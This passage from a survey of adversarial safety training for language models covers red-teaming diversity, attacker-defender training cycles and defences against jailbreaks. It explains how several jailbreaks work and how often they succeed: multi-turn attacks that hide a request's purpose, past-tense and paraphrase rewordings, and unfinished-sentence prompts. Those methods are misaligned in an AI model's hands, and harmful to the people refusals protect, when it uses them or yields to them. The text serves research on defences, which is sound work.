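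Variety can also be measured by counting the filled cells in a grid. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used a grid of 154 cells, combining 14 kinds of harm with 11 styles of attack, and judge models assigned each prompt to a cell. Two collections of harmful prompts, including the one from Bianchi and colleagues' LLaMA experiments, filled 11% to 13% of the cells. Rainbow Teaming filled 40% to 66%, depending on the target, and the paper's own method filled 96% to 98%. That method trains several attackers at once, each responsible for certain styles, and rewards them for succeeding in the cell they were assigned.

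Those figures measure only the variety of the attacks. Wang, Xue and colleagues did not train the targets on them, so the figures don't show how useful the attacks would be as corrective data. The cells can also be misleading. One published example is filed under uncommon dialects, but it is a garbled passage about rumours in a small town, with no obvious dialect. A judge scored the response 0.905 out of 1 for harm, although it begins by suggesting improvements to the story. To check their labels, the researchers had an independent model reclassify the styles, and a combined score for harm and coverage fell by only 2% to 10%. But the check kept the original harm scores, so it would not have caught responses that the first judge wrongly considered harmful.

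### Repeating the cycle

Samvelyan and colleagues expected that alternating between attack and training would make the model even more robust, but they did only one round of training. Other researchers have since repeated this cycle many times, and some methods, such as *MTSA* (2025), also reward the attacker for variety.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, did three runs of 12 rounds each with a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender. In each round, the attacker trained twice, and the defender trained once on up to 64 successful attacks paired with refusals. The attacks became more varied at first in two of the runs, then narrowed in all three to between 61% and 63% of their original spread. Over the same period, their success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% to about 40%. The later rounds therefore gave the defender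 many failures to learn from, but these were increasingly similar.

*CoDeL* (2026) trained a defender to protect AI agents from instructions hidden in the material they read, and attack success fell over ten rounds. In *RvB* (2026), a guardrail stopped none of the attacks in the first rounds and 45% by the last. *CHASE* (2026), however, reports three rounds in which attack success rose.

| Study | Attack success in the first round | Attack success in the last round |
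|---|---|---|
| Tava | About 4% | About 40% |
| *CHASE* | 51% | 76% |
| *RvB* | 100% | 55% |
| *CoDeL* | 29.4% | 3.2% |

These results don't necessarily conflict. The attacker's success rate against the current defender depends on which of them is learning faster, and the experiments gave them different chances to learn. Tava's attacker took roughly ten times as many training steps as the defender. The *CHASE* attacker succeeded more often partly by producing less convincing attacks, whose average rating for convincingness fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. A falling success rate may mean that the defender has become robust, or only that the attacker is stuck on a few tactics that the defender now recognizes.

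*CoDeL* also tested training against a fixed set of attacks. Their success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and then drifted to zero, so the model had little left to learn from later rounds. When the attacker kept learning too, the model improved more slowly but for longer. When only the attacker learned, its success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, which suggests that the fixed set had left out many attacks that would have worked.

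The best way to tell whether a defender is improving is to test every version of it against every version of the attacker. *FORK* (2026) did this with four attacker updates and four guardrail updates. With five attempts at each task, the attackers' average success rate fell from 51.0% against the original guardrail to 36.5% after one guardrail update and 32.7% after two. It then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. The share of legitimate tasks completed under attack rose from 58.1% to 64.1%, so the early gains did not come from blocking everything.

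The gains in *FORK* levelled off after two rounds, when about a third of the attacks still worked. The search was still finding effective attacks, since each new attacker did slightly better than the last against the guardrail it trained on. These results may overstate the guardrail's robustness, because the tests used the same 65 tasks as the training.

Repeated training can also make a guardrail weaker against attacks that earlier rounds addressed. The later guardrails in *RvB* kept improving against attacks from earlier rounds, but in *FORK* the third updated guardrail was most vulnerable to the second attacker, which existed before that guardrail was made. Testing with only the newest attacker would have missed the strongest one available.

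## Training on single messages and testing on conversations

Most of the corrective data described so far pairs one message with one response. But users have conversations with models, and an attacker can use a conversation to get help that the model would refuse to give all at once. Researchers call a message and its reply a turn, and they call an attack spread over several turns a multi-turn attack. Such an attack has a new format, and often uses a new method, for a model trained on single messages.

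### How a conversation can hide harm

A customer of the bookshop might ask whether the doctor in a detective novel appears in the sequel, then ask the same about the niece, the gardener and three other characters. Each question is ordinary, but after the sixth answer the customer knows which character went to prison, even though they never asked for the ending and no single reply revealed it.

A message like "And the last one?" can also be harmless or harmful depending on the conversation before it. The model's own replies also affect its next one, because they become part of the text it continues. After several turns of detailed talk about the plot, another detailed reply is the most natural continuation, even if the next question is about the final chapter.

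Training on single messages gives a model little reason to look for harm beyond the latest message. In every example, the harm is in the only message and the refusal follows immediately. A model could get all of these examples right by checking only the latest message, and it would never have seen a refusal that comes after several of its own helpful replies. This is a form of mismatched generalization, because the model can follow long conversations but its safety training did not include them.

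Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *TRACE* that longer conversations carry some added risk because they have more turns. If each response has at least a 2% chance of being unsafe, given that all earlier ones were safe, the chance of an unsafe response within ten turns is at least 18%. Li, Li and colleagues also prove that two models can have the same training loss on single prompts even though one fails at every turn of a conversation and the other never fails.

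Spreading a harmful request over several turns achieves little, however, if its purpose stays obvious. *Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of using several turns from the effect of disguising the purpose. It tested harmful requests with and without an innocent-seeming purpose, both in one message and over three turns. The models it tested are now old, but few studies have separated the two effects so clearly.

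| Form of the request | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, Llama 3 70B | Attack success, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, one message | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Direct, repeated over three turns | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Purpose hidden, one message | 64.7% | 20.4% | 36.8% |
| Purpose hidden, three turns | 87.6% | 52.4% | 13.4% |

Most of the attack's effect came from hiding the purpose of the request. Spreading the hidden request over three turns raised attack success for seven of the ten models in the study and lowered it for three, including Llama 3 8B. The researchers read the replies and found that the smaller models sometimes failed to follow the scenario and wrote meaningless plans. As with encoded requests, a more capable model can be easier to attack because it can follow requests that a weaker model can't.

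### The size of the gap

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Nathaniel Li and colleagues, 2024) exposed the problem early by studying human red-teamers who attacked models over several turns. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that these red-teamers defeated defences with reported near-perfect robustness to single messages, and that they did markedly better than automated attacks. Researchers still use the red-teamers' conversations as a test set, called MHJ.

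Qwen 3.5 9B, a newer model from 2026, has the same weakness. Li and colleagues tested the released version before doing any training of their own. Two sets of automatically generated single-message jailbreaks succeeded 7.0% and 5.8% of the time, while seven multi-turn attacks succeeded between 25.2% and 95.0% of the time.

Some of that difference comes from the design of the tests. A multi-turn attack counted as successful if any of the model's replies was harmful, so it had more chances than a single message. Five of the seven multi-turn attacks also adapted to the model's replies, whereas the single-message jailbreaks were fixed in advance. But adaptation can't be the whole explanation, because the other two multi-turn tests also replay fixed messages, and they succeeded 63.7% (MHJ) and 25.2% of the time.

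In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much single-turn safety training helps when models are tested on conversations. They compared versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images as well as text, made safer with other researchers' methods. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's average safety scores out of 100.

| Safety training | Single-turn safety | Multi-turn safety |
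|---|---|---|
| None added | 48.30 | 12.55 |
| TIS (single-turn) | 73.20 | 26.94 |
| SPA-VL (single-turn) | 73.53 | 23.81 |
| MMDPO (single-turn) | 59.99 | 13.10 |
| SaFeR-Steer (multi-turn) | 81.84 | 55.58 |

The scores of 73.20 and 26.94 aren't directly comparable because the two columns use different pass marks. A judge scored each response from −3 to 3 for safety. A single response passed only with a 3, while a conversation needed an average of at least 2.8 for safety, along with a high average for helpfulness. A correct refusal that lectures the user gets only a 2, so a conversation with two such refusals and four responses that score 3 averages 2.67 and fails. The 73% of conversations that failed may therefore include some in which nothing harmful happened.

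The model without added safety training also fell, from 48.30 to 12.55, which suggests that the multi-turn test is harder. Comparing the gains from training therefore measures the gap better. TIS added 24.9 points on single turns and 14.4 on conversations, so more than half of its benefit carried over. MMDPO added 11.7 points on single turns but only about half a point on conversations. How much carries over evidently depends on the training method as well as the data format.

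Hu and colleagues also trained the same model on single-turn and multi-turn versions of their own data. Supervised fine-tuning raised its multi-turn score from 12.55 to 21.77 with the single-turn data and to 41.61 with the multi-turn data. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the single-turn version's score to 17.14 and raised the multi-turn version's to 55.54. This is good evidence that models learn something from conversations that they don't learn from single messages, although the same pipeline produced the multi-turn training data and the test.

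The gains were smaller on an outside benchmark of conversations about images. Training on conversations helped at every length, but least in the longest ones. The full multi-turn method reduced attack success from 25.6% to 6.2% in two-turn conversations, a cut of about three-quarters, and from 33.5% to 20.8% in eight-turn conversations, a cut of less than two-fifths.

### Training on conversations

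An early set of corrective conversations, SafeMTData, came from an automated attack called ActorAttack. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more varied attack and used it to build a set about 20 times as large. The system drafts many different plans for each harmful request, carries them out, and revises them when the target model resists. The variety of the plans, measured as the average distance between embeddings, was 0.70 for X-Teaming and 0.28 for ActorAttack.

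To make the training data, they ran the system on 10,000 direct harmful requests from WildJailbreak and replaced the harmful replies in successful attacks with refusals. The resulting dataset, XGuard-Train, has 30,000 conversations. They then trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on general data alone, one on general data with SafeMTData, and one on general data with 14,000 conversations from XGuard-Train. The table shows the attack success rates, with two columns for X-Teaming because the paper gives two sets of figures.

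| Safety data | ActorAttack | X-Teaming, paper's table | X-Teaming, paper's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| SafeMTData | 8.9% | 93.7% | 49.1% |
| XGuard-Train | 18.9% | 52.2% | 22.6% |

According to a note to the paper's table, the 93.7% and 52.2% come from a stronger version of the attack, with more plans and longer conversations. The 80.5% isn't marked as coming from that version. The lower figures in the text may come from the standard version, but the paper doesn't confirm this. The headline claim of 28.3% better resistance than SafeMTData matches the lower figures. Because the attacks differed in strength, the table isn't evidence that SafeMTData made the model worse.

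With either set of figures, SafeMTData protected the model much better against the method that had generated it than against X-Teaming, while XGuard-Train gave more even protection. But the researchers used roughly nine times as many conversations from XGuard-Train as SafeMTData contains in total, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of amount.

The results for Qwen 2.5 7B are easier to compare because none is marked as using the stronger attack. Training on SafeMTData lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 21.4% to 8.8%, but X-Teaming's only from 79.2% to 77.4%. Training on XGuard-Train lowered X-Teaming's success rate to 40.9%, but ActorAttack's only to 18.2%. On this model, even XGuard-Train, the larger and more varied dataset, helped mainly against the attack method used to generate it.

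X-Teaming may be an especially hard test because it makes many attempts at each request. Rahman and colleagues used a simpler version, which didn't rewrite failed messages, to attack a Llama 3 8B model trained on SafeMTData. The attack succeeded on 70.7% of requests with 10 plans for each and on 97.6% with 40. If every plan had the same, independent chance of success, the 10-plan result would put that chance at about 12%, and 40 plans would succeed on 99% of requests. A model could therefore resist almost nine conversations in ten and still fail on nearly every request. Training on SafeMTData worked much better against Crescendo, another attack that wasn't used to create the dataset. Crescendo's success rate was 60.0% on the original Llama 3 8B and 12.0% on the trained model.

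### Correcting the earlier turns

In most corrective conversations, the model learns to refuse at the end, once the harmful request has arrived. In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also corrected earlier replies. Their attack explores a tree of possible conversations, which shows how often each turn leads to a harmful reply later. They collected the final harmful replies and the earlier replies at high-risk turns, had the model write a safer version of each, and used the pairs in preference training. The attacks that produced this data all targeted Llama 3 8B.

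| Model | Attack | Before training | Standard DPO | DPO with earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MUSE's own | 36.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | ActorAttack | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MUSE's own | 78.5% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | ActorAttack | 57.0% | 38.5% | 14.5% |

The training data did not include ActorAttack, so these results show protection against a new method. Correcting the earlier turns made the biggest difference against this attack, lowering its success rate on Qwen from 38.5% to 14.5%. Qwen remained far more vulnerable than Llama to the attack used to generate the training data, probably in part because the data contained Llama's failures, not Qwen's.

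A later comparison found almost the reverse. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied the MUSE defence to Qwen 2.5 7B and reported attack success rates of 6.3% for MUSE's own attack and 30.8% for ActorAttack. With SafeMTData, the rates were 9.4% and 3.1%. Each defence did better than the other against the attack used to generate its training data, though both gave some protection against the other attack. The two studies used different judges, and their attacks and training may have differed too, so it is hard to know how well the MUSE defence carries over to other attacks.

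Training on conversations can also make a model more or less resistant to single-message attacks. Yan and colleagues found that their defence reduced the success rate of one such attack on Llama 3 8B from 80.0% to 42.5%, but the rate on Qwen stayed at about 75%. In the later comparison, training on SafeMTData raised the success rate of direct requests on Qwen from 3.9% to 9.0%. A developer who replaced single messages with conversations, instead of combining the two, could make a model safer in conversations but more vulnerable to single messages.

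### A near-perfect result on a mild test

Training on RED QUEEN GUARD, a safety dataset that Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues made from their own attack, produced the lowest attack success rates. For each combination of 40 scenarios and 14 categories of harm, they took 20 conversations in which the attack succeeded, 11,200 in all, and paired the harmful replies with safe ones. Preference training on this data lowered attack success from 37.9% to 1.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 50.2% to 0.1% for Llama 3.1 405B.

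The test set was a tenth of the original attack set, and none of its conversations appeared in the training data. But the scenarios and categories were the same, so the models had trained on about 20 examples of nearly every combination in the test. The results are similar to those for the held-out archives in Rainbow Teaming, which used new prompts but the same attack method. The main results include no other attack method and no harmless conversations that resemble the attack. A model could score almost perfectly by refusing everyone who described one of the 40 situations, including people who described it honestly.

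Another of the researchers' results suggests that the effect was fragile. When they added 11,500 general preference pairs to the training of the 70-billion-parameter model, attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time instead of 1.3%. They suspected that the general pairs, which reflect the judgments of many workers, had no consistent standard of safety and conflicted with the corrective pairs.

### What the same conversations teach under different methods

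Ma and colleagues ran a stricter comparison by training every method on the same conversations. Half were harmful and covered five families of multi-turn attack. The rest were ordinary conversations of similar length and form, so that models could not infer the label from either feature. The researchers tested the models on new requests that used the attacks seen in training, and on three sets of conversations left out of training, including MHJ.

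One method, X-Boundary, changes a model's internal activity so that harmful and harmless conversations produce more clearly separated patterns. In Ma and colleagues' own method, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants and commits to a decision such as "refuse" before replying. This method uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for handling the last turn well. The team tried two kinds of reward, and the table shows the version that used an outside judge. The over-refusal figures come from the XSB test set.

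| Model | Training method | Safe, new requests with familiar attacks | Safe, MHJ | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 54.5% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 69.4% | 55.1% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | X-Boundary | 97.9% | 52.0% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explicit decision | 96.9% | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | None added | 49.2% | 22.3% | 15.6% |
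| Qwen3 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 59.9% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | X-Boundary | 68.0% | 27.4% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | Explicit decision | 90.1% | 63.1% | 42.6% |

X-Boundary made Llama almost perfectly safe against familiar attacks, but the model still failed on nearly half of the human-written attacks in MHJ. Testing Llama only on familiar attacks would have missed this weakness. On Qwen3, X-Boundary improved safety on MHJ by only 5 points while tripling over-refusal. Two of the five attack families in training came from the same 2024 study as MHJ, so it was not entirely new to these models.

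Training with the explicit decision did much better on MHJ, but over-refusal was also high. The decision mattered more than the assessment. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision and kept the assessment, safety on MHJ fell below that of the untrained model. Removing the assessment did much less damage and mainly made the model refuse more harmless prompts. Considering the user's purpose was apparently not enough unless the model also had to act on its conclusion.

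Llama's safety on MHJ ranged from 39.1% to 71.1% across all the methods, even though the training conversations were the same. That range is wider than many of the differences other studies attribute to data.

### Learning from 400 single messages

If the training method matters this much, a better one might make training on single messages more effective. One comparison in *SaFeR-Steer* hints at this. On the 7-billion-parameter model, SaFeR-VLM, which used only single-turn data, scored 55.19 for multi-turn safety, while supervised fine-tuning on conversations scored 50.31.

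*TRACE* provides stronger evidence. Li and colleagues trained five models on 400 harmful requests, each with a safe response and a rejected one, and no conversations. They then ran the seven multi-turn attacks on them. Every version of Llama 3.1 8B in the table except the original was trained on the same 400 pairs.

| Training method | Average success of seven multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|
| None added | 59.9% |
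| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.3% |
| DPO | 58.9% |
| TRACE without its word weights | 50.4% |
| DPO with TRACE's word weights | 41.3% |
| TRACE | 27.1% |

Ordinary training on these pairs did not reduce attack success in conversations, as the lookup account predicts. The full method more than halved it with the same data. Attack success under the full method averaged 29.0% across the five models and was lower than under any other method for every combination of model and attack.

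Much of the improvement came from how the method weights the words of the safe response. It compares the original model with a copy from which researchers have removed the tendency to refuse. A word gets a high score *r* if the original finds it much more probable than the copy does. Each word then gets credit for its own score and a share *λ* of the credit of the word after it:

*G* = *r* + *λ* × (*G* of the next word)

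Suppose the response begins "I cannot help", with scores of 2, 3 and 0, and *λ* is 0.5. If we ignore the rest of the response, "help" gets 0, "cannot" gets 3 and "I" gets 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. The first word has the most weight, although "cannot" had the highest original score. This makes sense if the first word largely determines whether a refusal follows. Average attack success rose from 27.1% to 43.6% when the researchers set *λ* to 0, so that each word had only its own score, and to 40.3% when they set it to 0.9.

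The method also lowers the probability of the rejected response, especially of the words whose probability is highest relative to the original model. Li and colleagues reason that very different conversations can end in similar harmful answers. A model that has become unlikely to write such an answer may not need to recognize every kind of conversation that leads to it.

They turn this idea into a theorem about coverage, defined here by the harmful purpose of a request instead of its wording or format. Let *ρ* be the share of the original model's risk that arises in situations with a matching training example. Training divides the probability of harmful words by at least e^*Δ* in those examples, and *ε* limits how much the probability can differ between an example and the matching point in a conversation. If risk doesn't increase anywhere else, the share of risk that remains is at most

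1 − *ρ* × (1 − e^(2*ε* − *Δ*))

With *ρ* at 80%, *Δ* at 3 and *ε* at 0.5, at most 31% of the risk remains. If *ε* is 1.5, the formula gives 100%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any reduction in risk. The theorem explains how training on single messages could protect a conversation, but it assumes a value for *ε*, and the most important question is whether *ε* is small for real conversations.

Greater caution explains some of the improvement. The trained Llama model refused 17.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 5.5% for the original. With a different setting, it refused 12.2% and the average attack success rate was 31.3%. W-DOOR, the strongest competing method on several of the models, refused a similar share, 11.8%, but had an attack success rate of 59.3%, so caution can't account for most of the difference. However, XSTest consists of single prompts, so a model might do well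 on it and still refuse too often in long, harmless conversations.

The protection was also much weaker against X-Teaming, the most persistent attack, which still succeeded 54.0% of the time on average across the five models and 76.7% on Qwen 3.5 9B. The size of the improvement on Qwen 3.5 27B is unknown because the paper lists the same figures for the original model as for Llama 3.1 8B on all seven attacks, probably through a copying error. The paper also gives two different averages for the best competing methods, 52.8% and 51.9%, but the difference hardly affects the comparison.

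Li and colleagues didn't train the same method on conversations, so their results don't show that multi-turn data is unnecessary. On MHJ, TRACE left Llama 3.1 8B with an attack success rate of 22.8%, while the best method in Ma and colleagues' comparison, which did train on conversations, left it with 28.9%. This comparison is rough, and the order of the two rates means little because the judges were different, but training on 400 single messages seems to have brought the model to about the same level.

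It is less clear that a model trained this way can notice harm that builds up over a conversation. Making harmful answers less likely should help when an attack ends in one recognizably harmful reply, which is mostly what these tests measure. It would not help in the bookshop example, where each reply about the sequel was harmless and only the six together gave away the ending.

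## Rewording requests in ways the training data did not cover

To test whether refusal depends on a request's meaning, researchers can reword single requests that a model already refuses and see whether it still refuses. This is simpler than spreading a request over a conversation, which changes many things at once. When Bianchi and colleagues trained models on questions and tested them on instructions, the models did worse even though only the grammar had changed.

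The test is informative only if the new wording asks for the same thing. In the bookshop example, "Who is the murderer?" and "Tell me who the murderer is" clearly ask for the same thing. A model might also name the murderer when asked "How did the first readers react to the ending?", but a good answer needn't include the name. Many of the rewordings researchers have tested fall between these two cases.

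### Questions about the past

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests in ten categories and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them as questions about the past and, separately, about the future. They made 20 attempts at each request in each tense and counted the attack as successful if any attempt drew a harmful response. GPT-4 judged the responses in the table, except in the column for a stricter judge, which required specific harmful details.

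| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, stricter judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

Repeated attempts explain only part of this, since a single attempt already worked on 57% of requests with GPT-4o. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 20 attempts would have worked on practically every request. They worked on 88%, so the attack must have consistently failed on some requests. On most models, the attack nearly always succeeded for hacking, fraud and economic harm, but succeeded less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the last three categories contain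 more obvious warning words, which remain when the tense changes.

Training against other attacks did not help much. R2D2 was adversarially trained against automatically optimized strings of text, but it was the most vulnerable model in the study to requests reworded in the past tense. A set of such strings had a 1% success rate against GPT-4o, compared with 47% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4o was the more vulnerable of the two to past-tense requests.

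The researchers suggest that the past tense may have worked better than the future tense because safety data contains more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or because models treat questions about history as more innocent. They also suggest that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but differently in different tenses, which would explain why refusal training often carries over to new languages. However, *PAST2HARM* (2026), a later study of models that handle images as well as text, found that changing only the verbs by a fixed rule worked much less well than having a language model rewrite the request, so the historical framing seems to matter more than the grammar.

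### Adding past-tense refusals

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tested whether fine-tuning could teach a model to refuse harmful requests reworded in the past tense. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They kept the refusals fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations mixed in with them. They measured over-refusal with 100 borderline but harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

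| Refusals as a share of the data | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Attack success, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

A few examples were enough to close the gap, but every mix that closed it raised refusals of harmless requests to at least 22%. The 2% mix may be the best of the four. It left the model about as resistant as Llama 3 8B, which refused 19% of the same requests.

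The original model refused every direct request, and training on examples based on 50 requests protected it on 50 others. This fits the idea that the model already recognized the harm and lacked only a link between the past-tense framing and refusal. But the researchers divided the requests at random, so both halves probably covered the same ten categories. A stricter test would train on past-tense questions about fraud alone and test on the other nine categories.

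The model might also have learned to refuse questions about the past in general. The training data had no harmless examples for contrast, such as benign questions about past crimes or wars, and the over-refusal test did not measure such questions separately. A model that refused every question about the past, even one about how a famous forger fooled museums, would get a perfect score on the past-tense attack, and the over-refusal test might not detect the unnecessary refusals.

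### Newer models and stricter judges

A year later, rewording requests in the past tense still worked on some leading models. As part of a mutual evaluation with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside its own models, using 60 prohibited questions, each in about 20 variations. The Claude models resisted most variations but were most vulnerable to the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed much more consistently. Older attacks such as "Do Anything Now" hardly worked on the Claude models any more, as one would expect if developers had trained them on well-known disguises without teaching them to ignore disguises in general.

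Two published answers that OpenAI counted as failures show how hard these results are to interpret. When asked about past methods of promoting racism, the Claude models described segregation laws, propaganda and pseudoscience, and noted why the history matters. Much of that could appear in a school textbook. When asked how restaurant owners had deceived health inspectors in the past, OpenAI's o4-mini gave a detailed account that someone could follow today. Only the second answer clearly gives the help that the original request sought.

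In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this problem. They collected 330 responses to 11 kinds of attack, including the past tense, and left out plain refusals. Human annotators counted a response as a success only if it fully answered the original harmful question. They then ran the judging method from the past-tense study on these responses, with GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4. The method caught 75.3% of the real successes, but only 39.9% of the responses it flagged were real successes. That works out to 138 flagged responses, compared with 73 successes counted by the annotators. The set consists of hard cases, so the error in the 2024 study was probably smaller, but the true rates may well be closer to the stricter judge's.

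Huang and colleagues tested the same attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models, using their own judge, and found that the attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models. Several attacks that reword a request or split it into parts succeeded much less often than their inventors had reported, because the model had answered a question that no longer matched the original request.

Rewording can still succeed against models from 2026. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that a single persuasive rewrite worked in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judges voted that it was. These rates are per attempt, so they look smaller than rates over 20 attempts. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would succeed at least once on about 8% of requests with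 Fable 5 and 80% with Fable 5.1. The real figures would probably be lower, because models resist some requests consistently, as GPT-4o did.

### Ordinary questions on the same subject

The past-tense rewrites were deliberate attempts to get around refusal. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) tested whether models also fail on questions that nobody designed as attacks. From each of 100 harmful requests, they made about 1,000 new questions using two methods. They asked GPT-4o for plain paraphrases, and they also gave it harmful answers to the original request and had it write questions that fit them. Questions written from answers often contained details from those answers. The researchers did not try to disguise anything or use feedback from the model under test.

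| Model | Original requests that worked | Requests with a working paraphrase | Share of all paraphrases that worked | Requests with a working answer-based question | Share of all answer-based questions that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 67% | 2.2% | 89% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 53% | 1.5% | 91% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 68% | 2.5% | 89% | 4.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 92% | 26.4% | 99% | 12.3% |
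| Mistral 7B | 35% | 91% | 35.7% | 97% | 9.5% |

About 98% of the paraphrases failed on GPT-4o, so the model must recognize more than the exact wording of its training examples. But most requests had at least one paraphrase that worked, which means a user who can try 1,000 versions of a harmful request will usually succeed.

The change in wording seems to matter as well as the number of tries. The researchers also put each original request to GPT-4o 100 times, with some randomness in its responses, and three of the 100 requests worked at least once. Ten times as many tries could raise that to 30 at most, well below the 67 that had a working paraphrase. The comparison is imperfect because the settings for randomness differed.

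The models in the first three rows never failed on the original requests under normal settings, and Addepalli and colleagues suspect that these well-known requests were in the models' training data. If so, the gap between the originals and the paraphrases suggests that the models rely partly on lookup. But some new questions may be easier to answer harmlessly. The judge compared each response with the new question, not the original request, so a success doesn't always mean that the model gave the help it had refused before. This matters most for the answer-based questions, which are related to the original requests but often ask for something different.

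Warning words may matter here too. A separate test on GPT-4 counted a question as successful only if it worked in at least three of four tries. Paraphrases succeeded for 80% of hacking requests but only 10% of requests involving physical harm, while answer-based questions succeeded for all the requests in both categories. Across all ten categories, paraphrases succeeded for 41% of requests and answer-based questions for 82%.

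If the lookup account is right, refusal should weaken as questions get further from the training examples. The study tested something close to this by using embeddings to measure how similar each new question was to its original, then calculating attack success on GPT-3.5 Turbo with only the questions above a given similarity. Success fell as the cutoff rose, but it was still close to 80% at a cutoff of 0.7, where 1 means identical. However, success would fall even if distance made no difference, because a higher cutoff leaves the attacker with fewer questions to try. The share of individual questions that succeed at each distance would be more informative. A direct test would also need to measure distance from the training examples, which outsiders can't see for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

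Three defences that look for strange text cut the success of earlier attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 21% or less. Answer-based questions still succeeded for 82% to 88% of requests against these defences, compared with 95% without a defence, because they read naturally.

### Unfinished sentences

A request can also be reworded as an unfinished sentence. In the bookshop, a customer might write a sentence about the final chapter that stops just before the murderer's name. The model can refuse, but the most natural continuation is the name.

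Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, compared complete questions with unfinished ones, using 210 harmful questions and nine kinds of cue that invite the model to continue, such as cues that introduce a method or an example. On average, complete questions drew some harmful content 26.4% of the time and unfinished ones 38.4%. With a stricter threshold for harm, the rates were 13.8% and 25.0%. When models refused, they tended to do so only after finishing the sentence, so the effect is partly due to competition between the objectives of continuing the text and refusing harmful requests.

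The main tests appear to have given the models text without a chat template. With the template, the gap nearly disappeared for Llama 3.1 8B, where the success rate was 16.7% for complete questions and 18.2% for unfinished ones. The gap was larger for Qwen3 4B, at 42.4% and 65.5%. The weakness can therefore also appear when a template is used, but its size depends heavily on the model.

To fix it, Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse immediately on 1,000 unfinished harmful prompts, which ended in a bare comma, a cue for an example or a cue for a method. The harmful requests came from another dataset, so the test requests were new. Among the endings used in training, attack success fell substantially for the method cue but stayed near its original level for the other two. Among the endings left out of training, it fell clearly for only one and rose for most, although most of the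 changes were small.

The researchers attribute this to shortcut learning. The method cue is distinctive, so a model can learn to refuse when it appears, whereas phrases that introduce examples are common in harmless text. This is close to what the lookup account predicts, but training on unfinished prompts reduced attack success more for complete questions than for unfinished ones, so the model had learned something beyond the three endings. It may have become more likely to refuse in general but still been unable to break off an unfinished sentence to do so.

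The same training made Qwen3 4B worse, so corrective responses that help one model can evidently harm another. Before this training, Qwen3 4B usually reinterpreted such prompts safely instead of refusing them. After training on abrupt refusals, it produced more harmful content and more incoherent text.

### Training a model to ignore the wrapping

Each of these fixes addresses one kind of rewording. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to teach the underlying rule that a model should respond to a disguised request as it does to the plain one, a property called invariance.

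Researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench and wrapped each in several kinds of jailbreak. They kept the cases in which a model refused the plain request but complied with the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. The simpler version of their method uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model to answer each wrapped request with its own refusal of the plain one. Nobody has to write new responses, and the target responses stay up to date when the developer changes the model's rules.

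The second version trains the model's internal activity instead of its words. Let *h*(wrapped) be the activity at some point while the model reads the wrapped prompt, and *h*₀(plain) the original model's activity at the matching point in the plain prompt. Training minimizes the average of

‖*h*(wrapped) − *h*₀(plain)‖²

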